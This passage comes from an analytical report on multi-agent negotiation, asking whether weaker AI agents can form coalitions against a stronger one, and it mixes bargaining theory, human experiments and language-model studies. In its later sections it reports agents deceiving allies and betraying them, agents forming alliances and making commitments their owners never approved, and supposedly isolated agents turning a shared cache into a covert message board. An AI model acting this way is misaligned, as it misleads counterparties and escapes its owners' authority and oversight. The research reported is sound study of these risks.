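The rivals that won the work did not always profit from it. When shippers were scarce, the simplest rule-based carrier got work 94 percent of the time, but its average price was $62 below the reference price. By undercutting the stronger policy, it passed the money to the shippers. Weak agents can therefore hurt a strong one without helping themselves, which is nearly the opposite of what a bloc tries to do. Two suppliers with cheap agents would gain little from a third supplier's excellent agent losing business if all three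 ended up selling at a loss.

Other strong carriers kept their lead. Three programs were near the top in every condition: one that calculated the expected value of each possible offer, a refined version of it, and one that imitated the refined version's offers. When shippers were scarce, these programs won work between 62 and 76 percent of the time and earned average margins of $64 to $75. The collapse is therefore better evidence about training an agent in isolation than about whether capable agents do well in crowded markets.

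Training with rivals present only partly solved the problem. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues also trained a policy that was rewarded only if it won the match. As a carrier, this policy kept its match rate above 91 percent throughout but earned only $29 to $36 on average. The researchers blame a flaw in its training, which gave it no information about how its other negotiations were going, so it couldn't learn when it was safe to ask for more.

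They also entered nine openly available language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Against two of the strongest programs, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a statistically significant margin and won none. These models are small or old by current standards, and each had only one set of instructions. The market is synthetic, and the researchers work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software.

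### Beating separate agents and beating a bloc

None of these studies reports a test of weaker agents bargaining as a bloc against a stronger one. The buyers in Liu and colleagues' market could not communicate, the carriers in the freight market competed for the same work, and the players in SidConArena could not make a joint refusal binding. The thesis mentions coalition dynamics in its abstract but describes no comparison between weak agents acting separately and the same agents acting as one party.

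This is a serious gap, because results against separate agents don't show whether a bloc would help or hurt S's opponents. Against separate agents, S got 8.4 out of 10 in the example with substitutes and 3.6 in the one with complements, while against a bloc it got 6 in both. Forming a bloc therefore helped S's opponents in the first example and hurt them in the second.

Supporters of the view can reply that language-model agents in open-ended talks are free to propose alliances. If strong agents still keep their lead, then useful alliances among weak agents either don't form or don't last. The preliminary results in the thesis give this argument some support, since they link coalitions with a growing advantage for the more capable agents. The results are discouraging for an owner who sends a cheap agent into a group negotiation and hopes it will find allies.

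But owners can form the coalition themselves. Where the law allows it, two suppliers can sign a joint-selling agreement before the talks begin and instruct one agent to negotiate for both. The agents then don't have to propose or defend an alliance during the negotiation, and their habit of accepting the first reasonable offer can't break it up. The experiments so far do not cover this case.

Even an experiment with a bloc could mislead if researchers recorded only who got the larger share. In the example with substitutes, they would count S's 6 as another win for the stronger agent, although A and B had more than doubled their income by forming a bloc.

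## Whether voting rules let numbers outweigh skill

In the examples so far, A and B could produce nothing without S, so every deal needed S's consent. Some groups decide by vote instead, and a majority can then bind a member that objects. In an American bankruptcy, for instance, a qualified majority of creditors can accept a plan to reorganise the firm. If every creditor sends an agent, several weak agents might outvote a strong one, however well it argues.

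The economists Eraslan and Merlo write that when more than two parties bargain, the voting rule is fundamental to who gets what. Suppose S, A and B have 10 to divide and one vote each. Under *majority rule*, two votes pass a division, so A and B can take 5 each and leave S with nothing. But S and A can do the same to B. Under *unanimity*, all three must agree, so no two of them can pass a division without the third.

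### The price of a vote

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of such votes in 1989. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the group votes on it without amendments. If the proposal fails, a proposer is again chosen at random. Suppose there are three members, each equally likely to be chosen, and delay does not reduce the value of what they divide.

After a failed vote, bargaining starts over, and by symmetry each of the three members can expect a third of the total. A member therefore accepts any offer of at least a third. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote, so it gives one partner 1/3, keeps 2/3 and gives the other member nothing. Each member is equally likely to end up in any of these three roles, so its average share is (2/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 1/3, as assumed. Under unanimity, the proposer has to give each of the others a third and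 keeps only a third.

This solution assumes that members don't reward or punish one another for past votes. Evdokimov (2026) notes in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* that the model may allow many other outcomes without this assumption.

The model has no measure of skill. One way to add it is to assume that S, the quicker and more fluent agent, makes more of the proposals. The table shows what S can expect if A and B share the remaining proposals equally and delay barely reduces the value of a deal.

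| Proposals made by S | S's expected share under majority rule | S's expected share under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 60% | 43% | 60% |
| 80% | 67% | 80% |

Majority rule lets numbers offset S's skill at getting to make more proposals, up to a point. S gains nothing until it makes more than half of them. If S could expect more than a third, A and B would have to offer it more for its vote than they offer each other, so they would stop including it in their own proposals. When S makes exactly half of the proposals, A and B always choose each other, and S averages a third because it takes two-thirds half of the time. Under unanimity, A and B need S's vote, so S keeps the full benefit of its extra proposals.

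### Too expensive to include

The same reasoning applies to an agent that holds out for more. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) studies a variant of the model in which talks may collapse after a failed vote, and members then get their fallbacks. In its worked example, three members divide 1, and the chance of collapse is one in three. Members A and B have fallbacks of 0, and member S has a fallback of 1/2.

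A member accepts a proposal if its share is at least the sum of two-thirds of what it expects if talks continue and one-third of its fallback. Under majority rule, this minimum is 1/4 for A and B and 1/3 for S, so A and B always choose each other as partners. S gets a share only when it makes the proposal, which happens a third of the time. It then keeps 3/4, so it can expect 1/4 overall, less than the 1/2 it would get with no deal. A and B can each expect 3/8. Under unanimity, S can expect 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

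S's advantage in this example is its position. But an agent that everyone knows to be a tough negotiator should face the same difficulty, because the others need only one more vote and can get it from an agent that will accept less. If S is skilled, it might see this and promise to accept less itself. The others would have little reason to believe the promise, since S would do better by voting no and waiting for its own turn to propose.

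Miller and colleagues tested the theory on students in Bilbao, who divided 100 tokens in groups of three. Under majority rule, the other players did leave out the player with the best fallback more often, but that player earned significantly less only when the fallbacks were most unequal, at 0, 0 and 60. Under unanimity, a good fallback was a clear advantage. Unanimity also made agreement harder, with 30 to 46 percent of first proposals passing, compared with 77 to 79 percent under majority rule. Each rejection carried a one-in-three risk of ending the talks.

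Psychologists had seen weaker players shut out a stronger one long before economists had this theory. In 1957, Vinacke and Arkoff published experiments with a three-player board game. *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions* (Vinacke and Gullickson, 1963) describes the game and summarises the earlier results. The experimenter rolls a die, and each player moves forward by the roll multiplied by their own weight. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the strongest player always wins if nobody forms an alliance. But any two players can combine their weights and beat the third once they agree on how to split a prize of 100 points.

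The two weaker players tended to join forces. Among 30 groups of male college students, 73 percent formed this alliance more often than chance would predict, while only 7 percent formed alliances with the strongest player more often than chance. The figures for 30 groups of women were 67 and 7 percent.

If only the ability to form a winning pair mattered, the three players would be equal. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, make this point about legislatures with three voting blocs and no majority holder: each bloc has the same real power, however many votes it has. (Discounting is the loss of value through delay.)

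The strongest player in the board game does have an advantage, though, because it wins if nobody allies. That gives it the best fallback, so under the theory of Miller and colleagues it would also demand the largest share in any alliance it joined.

David Kline offers other explanations for the results of experiments of this kind. The player who could win alone had a higher status than the others. The first pair to agree won, which put pressure on everyone to settle quickly. The prize was also worth so little that participants may have played as they thought the experimenter wanted. The weaker players may therefore have allied partly because of the game's design, and not only because of the price of a vote.

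When the weights were 3, 1 and 1, the strongest player could beat the other two even if they joined forces. With these weights, weak players in the college groups mostly approached the strong one first. Greater numbers helped only when the rules allowed the two weaker players to win together.

Group identity, as well as price, affects who pairs up. Tremewan (2010), in *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, assigned players to groups based on their taste in paintings and had them divide money by majority vote. When two players belonged to one group and the third to another, the two in the same group split the money between themselves more often, and the third earned significantly less.

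### Skill that enlarges the total

In the examples above, the total is the same whoever votes for the deal. But a capable agent may increase the total by finding a better contract, which gives the others a reason to include that agent. Evdokimov reports an earlier result for groups in which a coalition's total is the sum of its members' productivities. If all members are equally patient and equally likely to propose, requiring more votes either reduces the inequality of their expected payoffs or leaves it unchanged. Majority rule can therefore be worse than unanimity for the less productive members.

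Suppose A and B can share 10 between them, but any coalition that includes S has 12 to share. All three are equally likely to propose, two votes are enough, and delay barely reduces what they receive. A proposer must then offer S exactly 2 more than A or B for its vote. If the difference were smaller, A and B would always choose S as their partner, which would raise the share S could demand, and if it were larger, they would never choose S and that share would fall. In the solution, S can expect about 5.2 and A and B about 3.2 each. If all three must agree, the total is always 12 and each can expect 4.

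S does better under majority rule here because A and B compete for it as a partner. Even so, they leave it out of nearly a quarter of the deals and lose the extra 2. Evdokimov describes a similar inefficiency in a model by Casas, Gonzalez-Eiras and Loeper. In that model, coalitions can include unproductive members and exclude productive ones if each productive member adds little compared with the fixed part of the total. Majority rule thus weakens an agent that is skilled at claiming a larger share, but it can help one whose skill increases the total.

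### Three votes against four

A strong agent may also have more votes. Suppose one large agent has three votes, four small agents have one each, and any group with four of the seven votes can decide how to divide a total of 1. The large agent can win with any one small agent, and the four small agents can win without it.

An agent's Shapley value here is the probability that its votes turn a losing group into a winning one when the five agents join in random order. The large agent's votes do this if it joins second, third or fourth, so its value is 60 percent, although it has only 43 percent of the votes. The small agents share the remaining 40 percent equally, which gives them 10 percent each.

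If the four small agents vote together, they can take 1/4 each. But the large agent can offer one of them 0.30 and keep 0.70. The three who are left out can win the defector back with 0.34 and still have 0.22 each, and the large agent can then offer one of those three 0.25. This can continue forever because every division can be beaten by a better offer. To be safe, a division would have to give the large agent and any one small agent the whole total between them, or that pair would break away. Since this must hold for every small agent, all four would have to get nothing, and they would then do better by voting together. The small agents have enough votes to win, but they need some other way to keep members from accepting better offers.

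Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, had groups of five students at Ohio State University divide $60 under these voting weights. In the sessions that used Baron and Ferejohn's rules, each player's chance of proposing was proportional to its votes. The theory predicts that the large player will get 3/7 of the money on average and each small player 1/7. A small proposer keeps 4/7 whether it pays the large player 3/7 or three small players 1/7 each. The theory predicts that it will choose the large player a quarter of the time.

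In practice, small proposers chose the large player in 70 percent of the coalitions that had no more members than they needed, and in 74 percent once the players had experience. They kept about half of the money when they allied with the large player and a third when they allied with the other small players. Small players almost never accepted the $8.57 that their votes were worth in theory, and a proposer who left out the large player needed three of them. Satisfying the large player therefore cost less than satisfying three small players who each wanted a fair share.

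Fréchette and colleagues then let the large player keep only a third of its winnings, as if it were the spokesman for a bloc of three who shared equally. Small proposers now chose the large player as a partner only about 40 percent of the time, and gave it about 72 percent of the money when they did. Combining these shares with the chances of proposing gives the bloc roughly half of the money, compared with the 43 percent that three separate voters out of seven equals would expect, although this estimate ignores coalitions with more members than they needed. A bloc that keeps all its votes can therefore gain a little under majority rule, unlike the mergers that cost their members a veto.

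### When nobody can tell who is weak

To take advantage of majority rule, a proposer has to know who will accept the smallest share, which can require looking several steps ahead. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) give an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar by majority vote. Alice proposes first, then Bob if her proposal fails, then Carol if his does. If all three proposals fail, suppose that Alice gets 10 cents, Bob 20 and Carol 50.

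Alice can take practically the whole dollar in the first round, even though Carol seems to be in the strongest position. In the last round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 10 cents and keep 90. Bob, who proposes before Carol, would therefore pay Alice 10 cents rather than buy Carol's more expensive vote, and keep 90 himself. Carol would then get nothing, so she has no reason to reject even the smallest offer from Alice in the first round.

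Agranov and colleagues tested whether people can work this out, using games of one, two and three rounds. They ran separate sessions at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where students average 795 on a standard mathematics test, and the University of California, Irvine (UCI), where they average 675. In the one-round game, the weak partner was obvious because one player had a fallback of 5 percent of the prize and the other had 90 percent. Nearly every proposer who sought a single partner chose the weak one, and proposers tried to keep an average of 77 percent of the prize at Caltech and 70 percent at UCI.

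In the two-round game, the player with the 90 percent fallback was the weak one, because the other player would propose next. Among offers to a single partner, 12 percent went to the wrong player at Caltech, compared with nearly two-thirds at UCI. Analytical skill therefore greatly affected how well players could spot a weak partner.

It made less difference to the result when the game had three rounds. Among accepted first offers, the share that split the money equally within the coalition rose from 22 percent in the one-round game to 52 percent in the three-round game at Caltech, and from 13 to 81 percent at UCI. In many of these deals, two players took half each and left the third with nothing.

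A proposer might offer half because it has no idea what a partner will accept. Suppose the chance of acceptance rises in proportion to the offer $x$. If the proposer expects nothing after a rejection, it should maximise $x(1-x)$, which gives $x = 1/2$. If it expects a share $d$ after a rejection, its best offer is $(1-d)/2$, or 40 percent when $d$ is 0.2.

Offers to a single weak partner were close to the best a proposer could have made, given how people voted. In the longer games, weak players were less aware of their weakness, and voters gave more weight to fairness. A strong agent that calculates correctly could therefore still fail to exploit weak agents that don't realise they are weak. The experiment did not test this directly, because students from the two universities never played against each other.

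### How language models vote

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) compared the two voting rules in negotiations among three copies of a language model. Each copy represented a group and had instructions to get it the best payoff. One copy made an opening offer, the other two made counteroffers, and the first then chose a single plan for the final vote. If the vote failed, every group got its fallback.

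GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had eight plans, exactly one of which left all three groups better off than their fallbacks. Ali ran each game twice under each rule, once with the messages that accompanied the counteroffers and once without, which gave 24 final offers per rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than no deal. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited all three groups.

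Unanimity protected the group that would have lost, but it rarely led to a better deal. The agents were good at refusing bad plans but struggled to propose acceptable ones. The representative that chose the final plan put the compromise to a vote in only two of the 24 cases, and the other two never nominated it in a counteroffer.

Ali studied this weakness in 60 further games under unanimity, using the model Qwen3-Next-80B. Each game had four plans, two of which benefited everyone. In one game, the proposer's group would get 41 without a deal, and the other two groups would get 42 each. The second representative requested a plan that paid the proposer's group 51, the second group 58 and the third 60. The proposer instead offered a plan that paid them 77, 33 and 71, and the second representative voted it down. Another plan would have paid them 57, 47 and 50, which was better for everyone than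 no deal and better for the proposer's group than the requested plan.

Showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised the number of agreements that benefited everyone from 6 of 60 to 31 of 60. The proposer already had a reminder that it needed three votes, and it knew all the payoffs, so it could have counted the groups itself. Even with the counts, it did only about as well as choosing plans at random, which would have produced an offer that benefited everyone half the time. Across both conditions, the voters, who never saw the counts, approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone. In the other 83 cases, the group that stood to lose vetoed the offer.

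These results concern the voting rule and do not directly test a gap in capability, because the same model filled every seat in each study. A stronger proposer would presumably work out for itself which plans could pass. Under unanimity, it could have chosen the plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which gave it the most it could get while leaving both weaker parties better off. Under majority rule, it would need only one of their votes and could take the 77 at the other's expense.

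## Whether weaker agents can hold a coalition together

In the example with substitutes, A and B get 2 each as a bloc, and S keeps 6. When they bargain apart, they get 0.8 each, and S keeps 8.4. The bloc's result depends on neither A nor B signing separately, so S has good reason to try to split them. It can make a *divide-and-conquer offer*, which gives one member a better deal to break the coalition so that S can give the other less.

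### What it costs to buy a member

Suppose S offers A an amount $x$ to leave the bloc and sign alone. Once A has signed, B gets 0.8, the same as when the two bargain apart, and S keeps

$$10 - x - 0.8 = 9.2 - x.$$

This is more than 6 whenever $x$ is below 3.2, and A gains by leaving for anything above 2. If S pays A 2.5, for instance, S keeps 6.7 and both do better than under the bloc, while B drops from 2 to 0.8. The bloc holds only if a member who leaves faces a penalty of at least 1.2, because A would then want at least 3.2 to leave and S would gain nothing by paying it.

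With other numbers, S would pay up to $w v_1$ for a defection, and a member's share of the bloc's income is $w v_2/2$. Leaving must therefore cost at least

$$w\left(v_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}v_2\right).$$

Each member's gain from forming the bloc is exactly the same amount. So the more a bloc is worth to its members, the more it takes to keep them in it. If the members are complements, the expression is negative. S has no reason to break up the makers of the lock and the key, because their bloc already benefits S.

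No division of their 4 would keep both A and B from leaving for S, because each would need 3.2, or 6.4 in total. B could give A up to 1.2 of its own share to stay, which would just match the most S would offer. But B would then have only 0.8 left, and S could win B over by offering slightly more, much as the large agent in the voting example could always tempt another small one.

Larger coalitions are more fragile. Suppose S needs a part from only one of several identical suppliers, and the deal is worth 10. If the suppliers bargain together, they get 4 in total, but S would pay up to 4 to a single supplier that broke away.

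| Suppliers in the bloc | Each member's share | Cost of leaving needed to hold the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 3.60 |

In a bloc of ten, each member would have to put at risk nine times what it expects to earn.

In the example with two suppliers, S may not have to pay 2. If B signs separately, A gets 0.8 by holding out. If A thinks B will hold out with probability $q$, it expects $0.8 + 1.2q$ from staying in the coalition and does better to leave for any higher offer. Game theorists call this kind of problem a *stag hunt*, after hunters who catch a stag if they all keep their posts, but do better to chase a hare if they doubt one another. A rumour that B is about to sign could lower $q$ and so help S as much as raising its offer would.

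Ilya Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) analyses situations in which one party contracts with several others and each contract affects what the rest can get. Here, A's separate contract leaves B 1.2 worse off, and neither S nor A has to compensate B. *Divide and Conquer*, by Eric Posner, Kathryn Spier and Adrian Vermeule, uses two standard games, the stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, to classify ways of dividing opponents. The difference between the games matters for A and B because reassurance can resolve the mistrust in a stag hunt but doesn't make an offer of 2.5 less attractive.

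### Coalitions that no outsider attacks

When language-model agents choose their own groups, they often settle into ones that no agent prefers to leave. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), six agents sorted themselves into teams to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, the agents compared their own team with the alternatives and stated which they preferred, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent preferred another team, or after 30 rounds.

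Guo and colleagues mainly measure *Nash stability*. A grouping is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move by itself to another team or work alone. They wrote prompts that took each agent through five steps, such as assessing what the members could contribute and estimating how much effort coordination would take. With these prompts, 73.2 percent of 400 episodes ended in a stable grouping, compared with 58.4 percent with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 41.8 percent when agents simply had to name a preference. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to consistency. When asked again, agents with the five-step prompts gave the same preference 86 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for agents that simply had to name one.

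Nash stability is too weak a test for a bloc that faces S. The bloc passes it if A's only alternative is to bargain alone for 0.8, because A would rather stay. But S's offer is a joint move by S and A, so the relevant test is *core stability*, which rules out profitable joint moves, as the core did in Aumann's markets. The bloc fails that test because S and A both gain at any price between 2 and 3.2. The experiment had no outsider who could pay a member to defect.

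The 73.2 percent also doesn't show how the agents would respond to a good offer. The study values a team by subtracting a coordination cost from the members' combined skills and dividing the result equally. By that formula, the first GPT-4 agent is worth about 0.57 alone and gets at most 0.19 in any pair, and larger teams do worse still. An agent that calculated correctly would always leave to work alone, so a team that passed the test did so because its members consistently stated a preference for it, whether or not they gained by staying. That consistency is useful, since a bloc can't survive members who change their minds at random.

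### Promises in a game with one winner

A game based on the board game *Risk* gives agents much stronger reasons to desert one another. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions, and the first player to achieve theirs wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent, but the rules don't enforce any promises they make. A player can also place troops on an opponent's territory as support.

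The agents ran on six models: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash Lite, Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers drew agents at random from this pool and tracked one seat across 162 starting positions. The agent in that seat won 22.2 percent of the games. When it could neither start nor receive conversations, its win rate fell to 12.3 percent. Its opponents could still talk to one another, so the drop measures the effect of being left out of everyone's deals.

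The agent's win rate fell to 16.7 percent when it was told to pick one ally and return to it every turn, although the drop could be due to chance. The agent also became more dependable, keeping 77.0 percent of its agreements, up from 70.6, and deceiving its partner in 7.4 percent of negotiations, down from 21.1.

In a separate comparison, 40 people played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and the researchers replayed the same starting positions with an AI agent in the human's place.

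| Player in the seat | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix of the six models | 22.0% | 70.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 77.7% | 31.2% |
| People | 41.5% | 65.4% | not measured |

A program checked whether players' later moves matched their agreements. GPT-5.2 read the agents' private reasoning to detect deception, so there is no deception figure for people.

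Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, kept more of its agreements than the mixed group did, but it also deceived its partners more often. An agent can do both by keeping its promises while hiding its aims. In one game that O'Neill and colleagues describe, a player hid from an ally that their objectives conflicted, kept the alliance going for most of the game, and turned on the ally in the final turn to win.

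Gemini won about twice as often as the mixed group, even though its three opponents were free to unite against it. However, the opponents knew one another only by colour and had no direct way to tell who was strong, which weakens the result as evidence that a strong agent keeps its lead in a group. Gemini promised support about 0.52 times per deal and received a promise only 0.27 times, so it did not win by extracting deals that were one-sided in its favour. Much of its lead may have come from playing the board well.

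Agents from the mixed group won more often when the researchers told them to deceive opponents where necessary. Their win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 percent, and the share of negotiations with deception rose from 21.1 to 83.0 percent. They also kept fewer of their agreements, 62.2 percent compared with 70.6 percent before. Instructions to bargain more aggressively raised the win rate nearly as much, to 30.9 percent.

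If suppliers' agents kept their word 70 percent of the time, A could expect 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.7 = 1.64 from holding, so S could break the bloc by offering A slightly more than 1.64 instead of slightly more than 2. If five suppliers each had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of one another, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time.

These rates probably overstate how unreliable suppliers are, because the game has only one winner. At least one member of every alliance must lose, whereas A and B can both collect 2 and do so again next month. The game also has no surplus to divide, and a narrow win counts the same as an easy one, so the win rates can't show how much of a lost share a coalition recovers. They do show that access to partners is valuable, and that agents break many promises when only the other players' reactions discourage them.

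### Alliances that nobody asked for

Suppliers that expect to need each other again have more reason to be loyal. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) created such a setting by giving five coding agents separate programming tasks but only one computer to run their programs on. Each agent had a deadline and a budget of credits. Before each round on the computer, the agents declared bids, could message one another privately, and voted on who would go first and for how long. The instructions made bids the main basis for the order and didn't mention alliances.

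Agents running on several recent models formed alliances. In one run on the model GLM-5.3, two agents made identical bids for the same slot, and one gave way in return for support at their next tie. They tied again in the following round, and the agent that owed support voted to let its partner go first, although its messages in that round argued for the opposite order. One agent wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" when explaining why it was honouring an earlier deal.

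Three AI judges classified the behaviour in each round. *Loyalty* here means an agent gave up a better option to honour an alliance, and *exclusion* means allies favoured each other over an agent with a similar claim.

| Model | Rounds with a coalition forming | Rounds with loyalty | Rounds with exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 27% | 6% | none reported |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 11% | 2% |
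| Kimi K3 | 10% | 1% | 3% |

None of the three behaviours appeared in the other four models, which were the older Kimi K2.6 and three cheaper or smaller models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b). With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna used a wider range of tactics but still formed no coalitions. The agents that formed coalitions were mostly the strong ones, which counts against the hope that weak agents will band together against a strong one. Kumar and colleagues warn that if cheaper agents can't join the alliances of frontier agents, their users may be at a systematic disadvantage.

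The judges also looked for agents that tried to keep two rivals from coordinating by giving them inconsistent information in private conversations, either by making things up or by leaving things out. This happened in less than 1 percent of GLM-5.2's rounds and in none of the other models' rounds. These low rates are only mildly reassuring, because all the agents in a run used the same model and none stood to gain as much from a broken alliance as S does. The tactic is also cheaper for S than a bribe, because it exploits A's doubts about B instead of offering A a better price.

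GLM-5.3's agents formed coalitions in 27 percent of rounds when they could remember earlier rounds, and never formed them without that memory. As a run went on, bids rose and the coalitions tended to give way to bidding wars. An approaching end is a common reason for cooperation to collapse, since there is less future business to protect. But Kumar and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to their own design. After each task, the agents wrote reports that encouraged them to drop any strategy that had failed to complete it, and almost every strategy failed because the tasks were nearly impossible in the time allowed.

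In some runs, one agent started with 1,500 credits and the others with 1,000, which is the closest the experiment comes to having a strong outsider. The richer GLM-5.3 agent got the first slot in 45 percent of the rounds it entered while it had most of its budget, and in 11 percent once most of it was gone. For the richer GPT-5.6 Luna agent, the figures were 84 and 53 percent. With unequal budgets, bids rose during the run for both models. Kumar and colleagues don't say whether the poorer agents ever combined against the richer one.

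### An older test with a saboteur at the table

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2024), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted a classroom negotiation game for groups of language models. Six parties negotiate five issues in a building project. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it must reach. One party makes the first and last proposals. A deal passes if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the proposing party and one other with a veto.

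Any one of four of the six parties can therefore be left out of a deal, but only one at a time. Of the 720 possible deals in the main version, 55 can pass and only 12 of those satisfy everyone, so the other 43 leave one party below its minimum. GPT-4 agents reached a deal that could pass in 81 percent of games and one that satisfied all six parties in 33 percent. In nearly half of the games, the group reached a deal at one party's expense, though nobody had told it to exclude anyone.

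When one agent was told to sabotage the talks, the first figure fell from 81 to 63 percent, and to 58 percent when the saboteur had a particular target. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiment with two other models and found no such fall. GPT-4o mini reached a passing deal in 55 percent of ordinary games, 90 percent with a saboteur and 70 percent when the saboteur had a target. Qwen2.5-72B stayed at 85 percent in all three cases. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so the jump from 55 to 90 percent is a difference of seven games. As in the original study, the targeted agent scored lower than it did when the saboteur had no target. A hostile agent may therefore find it easier to hurt one member of a group than to stop the group from agreeing.

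The reproduction also limits what this test can show about stronger and weaker agents, because which model negotiates better depends on the version. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80 percent of games in the main version and none in another, while GPT-4o mini succeeded in 55 percent in both. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that comparisons between models are ambiguous.

### Ways to make leaving costly

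None of these experiments let agents make binding commitments. O'Neill and colleagues leave penalties for broken deals, such as a loss of troops, to future work, and Kumar and colleagues also leave punishments that agents might devise for later study. The case for any remedy therefore rests on calculation and on experience with human groups.

A *binding contract* between A and B could require either one to compensate the other for leaving. B loses 1.2 if A signs alone, and compensation of that amount is exactly enough to hold the bloc together. A would then want 3.2 from S, and S would no longer gain from making the offer. This holds for any two-member bloc, because the remaining member's loss always equals $w(v_1 - v_2/2)$. However, A pays nothing if B can't prove that A signed, and a lawsuit over 1.2 may not be worth the cost to a small firm.

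Software agents allow a simpler version of the contract. A's owner can transfer the authority to sign deals from A's agent to the agent that speaks for both suppliers. S could then talk to A's agent indefinitely without getting a deal. It would have to approach the owner, who is slower to reach and less prone than many language models to accept the first reasonable offer.

Under an *exit penalty*, each member leaves a deposit of at least 1.2 with a third party and loses it to the other member if it signs alone. The members need no court, and a program can hold and release the money. Large blocs of small firms seem to need this device most but are the least able to afford it. Two suppliers that expect to earn 2 each can probably find 1.2, but ten suppliers of identical parts would each have to deposit 3.6 to protect an income of 0.4.

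*Open offers* put the restriction on S. Suppose a marketplace requires S to make any offer to one member available to the other on the same terms. To tempt them, S would have to pay each more than 2, and it would keep less than the 6 it gets from the bloc. The members need no deposit. S could still offer 1 to each and hope they panic, but an agent has less reason to panic if it can see that its partner has not signed. A weaker rule would only make S's offers visible. B could then respond to a bid for A, but only out of its own share. Only someone with power over S could impose either rule, and S may own the marketplace.

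*Repeated dealings* make leaving costly without any formal device. Suppose A and B sell to a different buyer each month, every buyer is like S, and a supplier that leaves the bloc gets 0.8 a month from then on. Let A value next month's income at a fraction $\delta$ of this month's. Staying is better than accepting 3.2, the most a buyer would pay, if

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3.2 + \frac{0.8\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

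which holds when $\delta$ is at least one half. Most firms are far more patient than that over a month.

The protection is much weaker when the same buyer returns every month. Breaking the bloc then raises S's income by 2.4 in every later month, while A loses only 1.2 a month because B bears the rest. S can pay A for its entire future loss at the start and still profit, no matter how patient A is. S might hold back if it expects A and B to reconcile after the payment and form the bloc again. A coalition that forgives quickly could therefore be harder to buy off than one that punishes a defector forever, although quick forgiveness also makes each member more willing to defect.

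The remedies would work best together. Two firms selling to one buyer could sign a joint-selling contract, give one agent sole authority to sign, and use a deposit to guard against an owner making a private deal. Loyalty between the agents seems the least reliable protection, because the agents in O'Neill and colleagues' game often broke their word and the alliances in SCARCE turned into bidding wars.

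### What outsiders pay

From the buyer's side, A and B act as a cartel, because they are competing sellers who have agreed not to undercut each other and have arranged to punish whoever does. Strong sellers could use the same devices. Two suppliers as skilled as S would need a deposit of 1.5 instead of 1.2, and their bloc would raise their joint income from 2 to 5.

In the example, the total stays at 10, so S loses whatever the bloc gains. Real buyers may respond to higher prices by buying less or by charging their own customers more, and then people who took no part in the negotiation are also worse off. A supplier outside the bloc may gain from the higher price or may lose its business, depending on whether the members can keep it out.

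SCARCE suggests that agents could end up in such arrangements without being instructed to. Kumar and colleagues compare a standing agreement to take turns with *bid rotation*, in which supposed rivals decide in advance who will win each contract. They add that exclusion shifts access from some users to others without anyone authorising it, and that agents make commitments their owners never approved. A firm's agent could therefore join a cartel without the firm intending it. Kumar and colleagues also cite an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated turned a shared software cache into a message board and pressed one another to honour earlier commitments.

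Competition law generally forbids rival sellers to agree on prices. American law makes exceptions for trade unions and for farmers who market their crops jointly, but not for two makers of the same bolt. Courts won't normally enforce a price-fixing contract, which has long made cartels unstable. Authorities add to the instability by promising leniency to the first member that confesses, which is a divide-and-conquer offer made by the state instead of S. A deposit that a program holds and pays out automatically would weaken both checks, because it needs no court and a member that confessed could lose more money than leniency would save it.

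A marketplace could protect buyers from cartels by offering enforceable coalitions only to sellers that together supply a small part of the market, since buyers could still turn to other sellers. But the stronger agent could do the same, so such a coalition would have little bargaining power against it.

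## Whether several weaker agents can match one stronger negotiator

Even a coalition that holds together needs someone to bargain for it. In the example with substitutes, A and B's bloc gets 4 but would get 5 if it bargained as well as S, so closing the skill gap is worth 1 to its members. They could try to close it by combining their agents' judgements, dividing the work among them, or jointly paying for a stronger agent to represent them.

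### Quantity in place of quality

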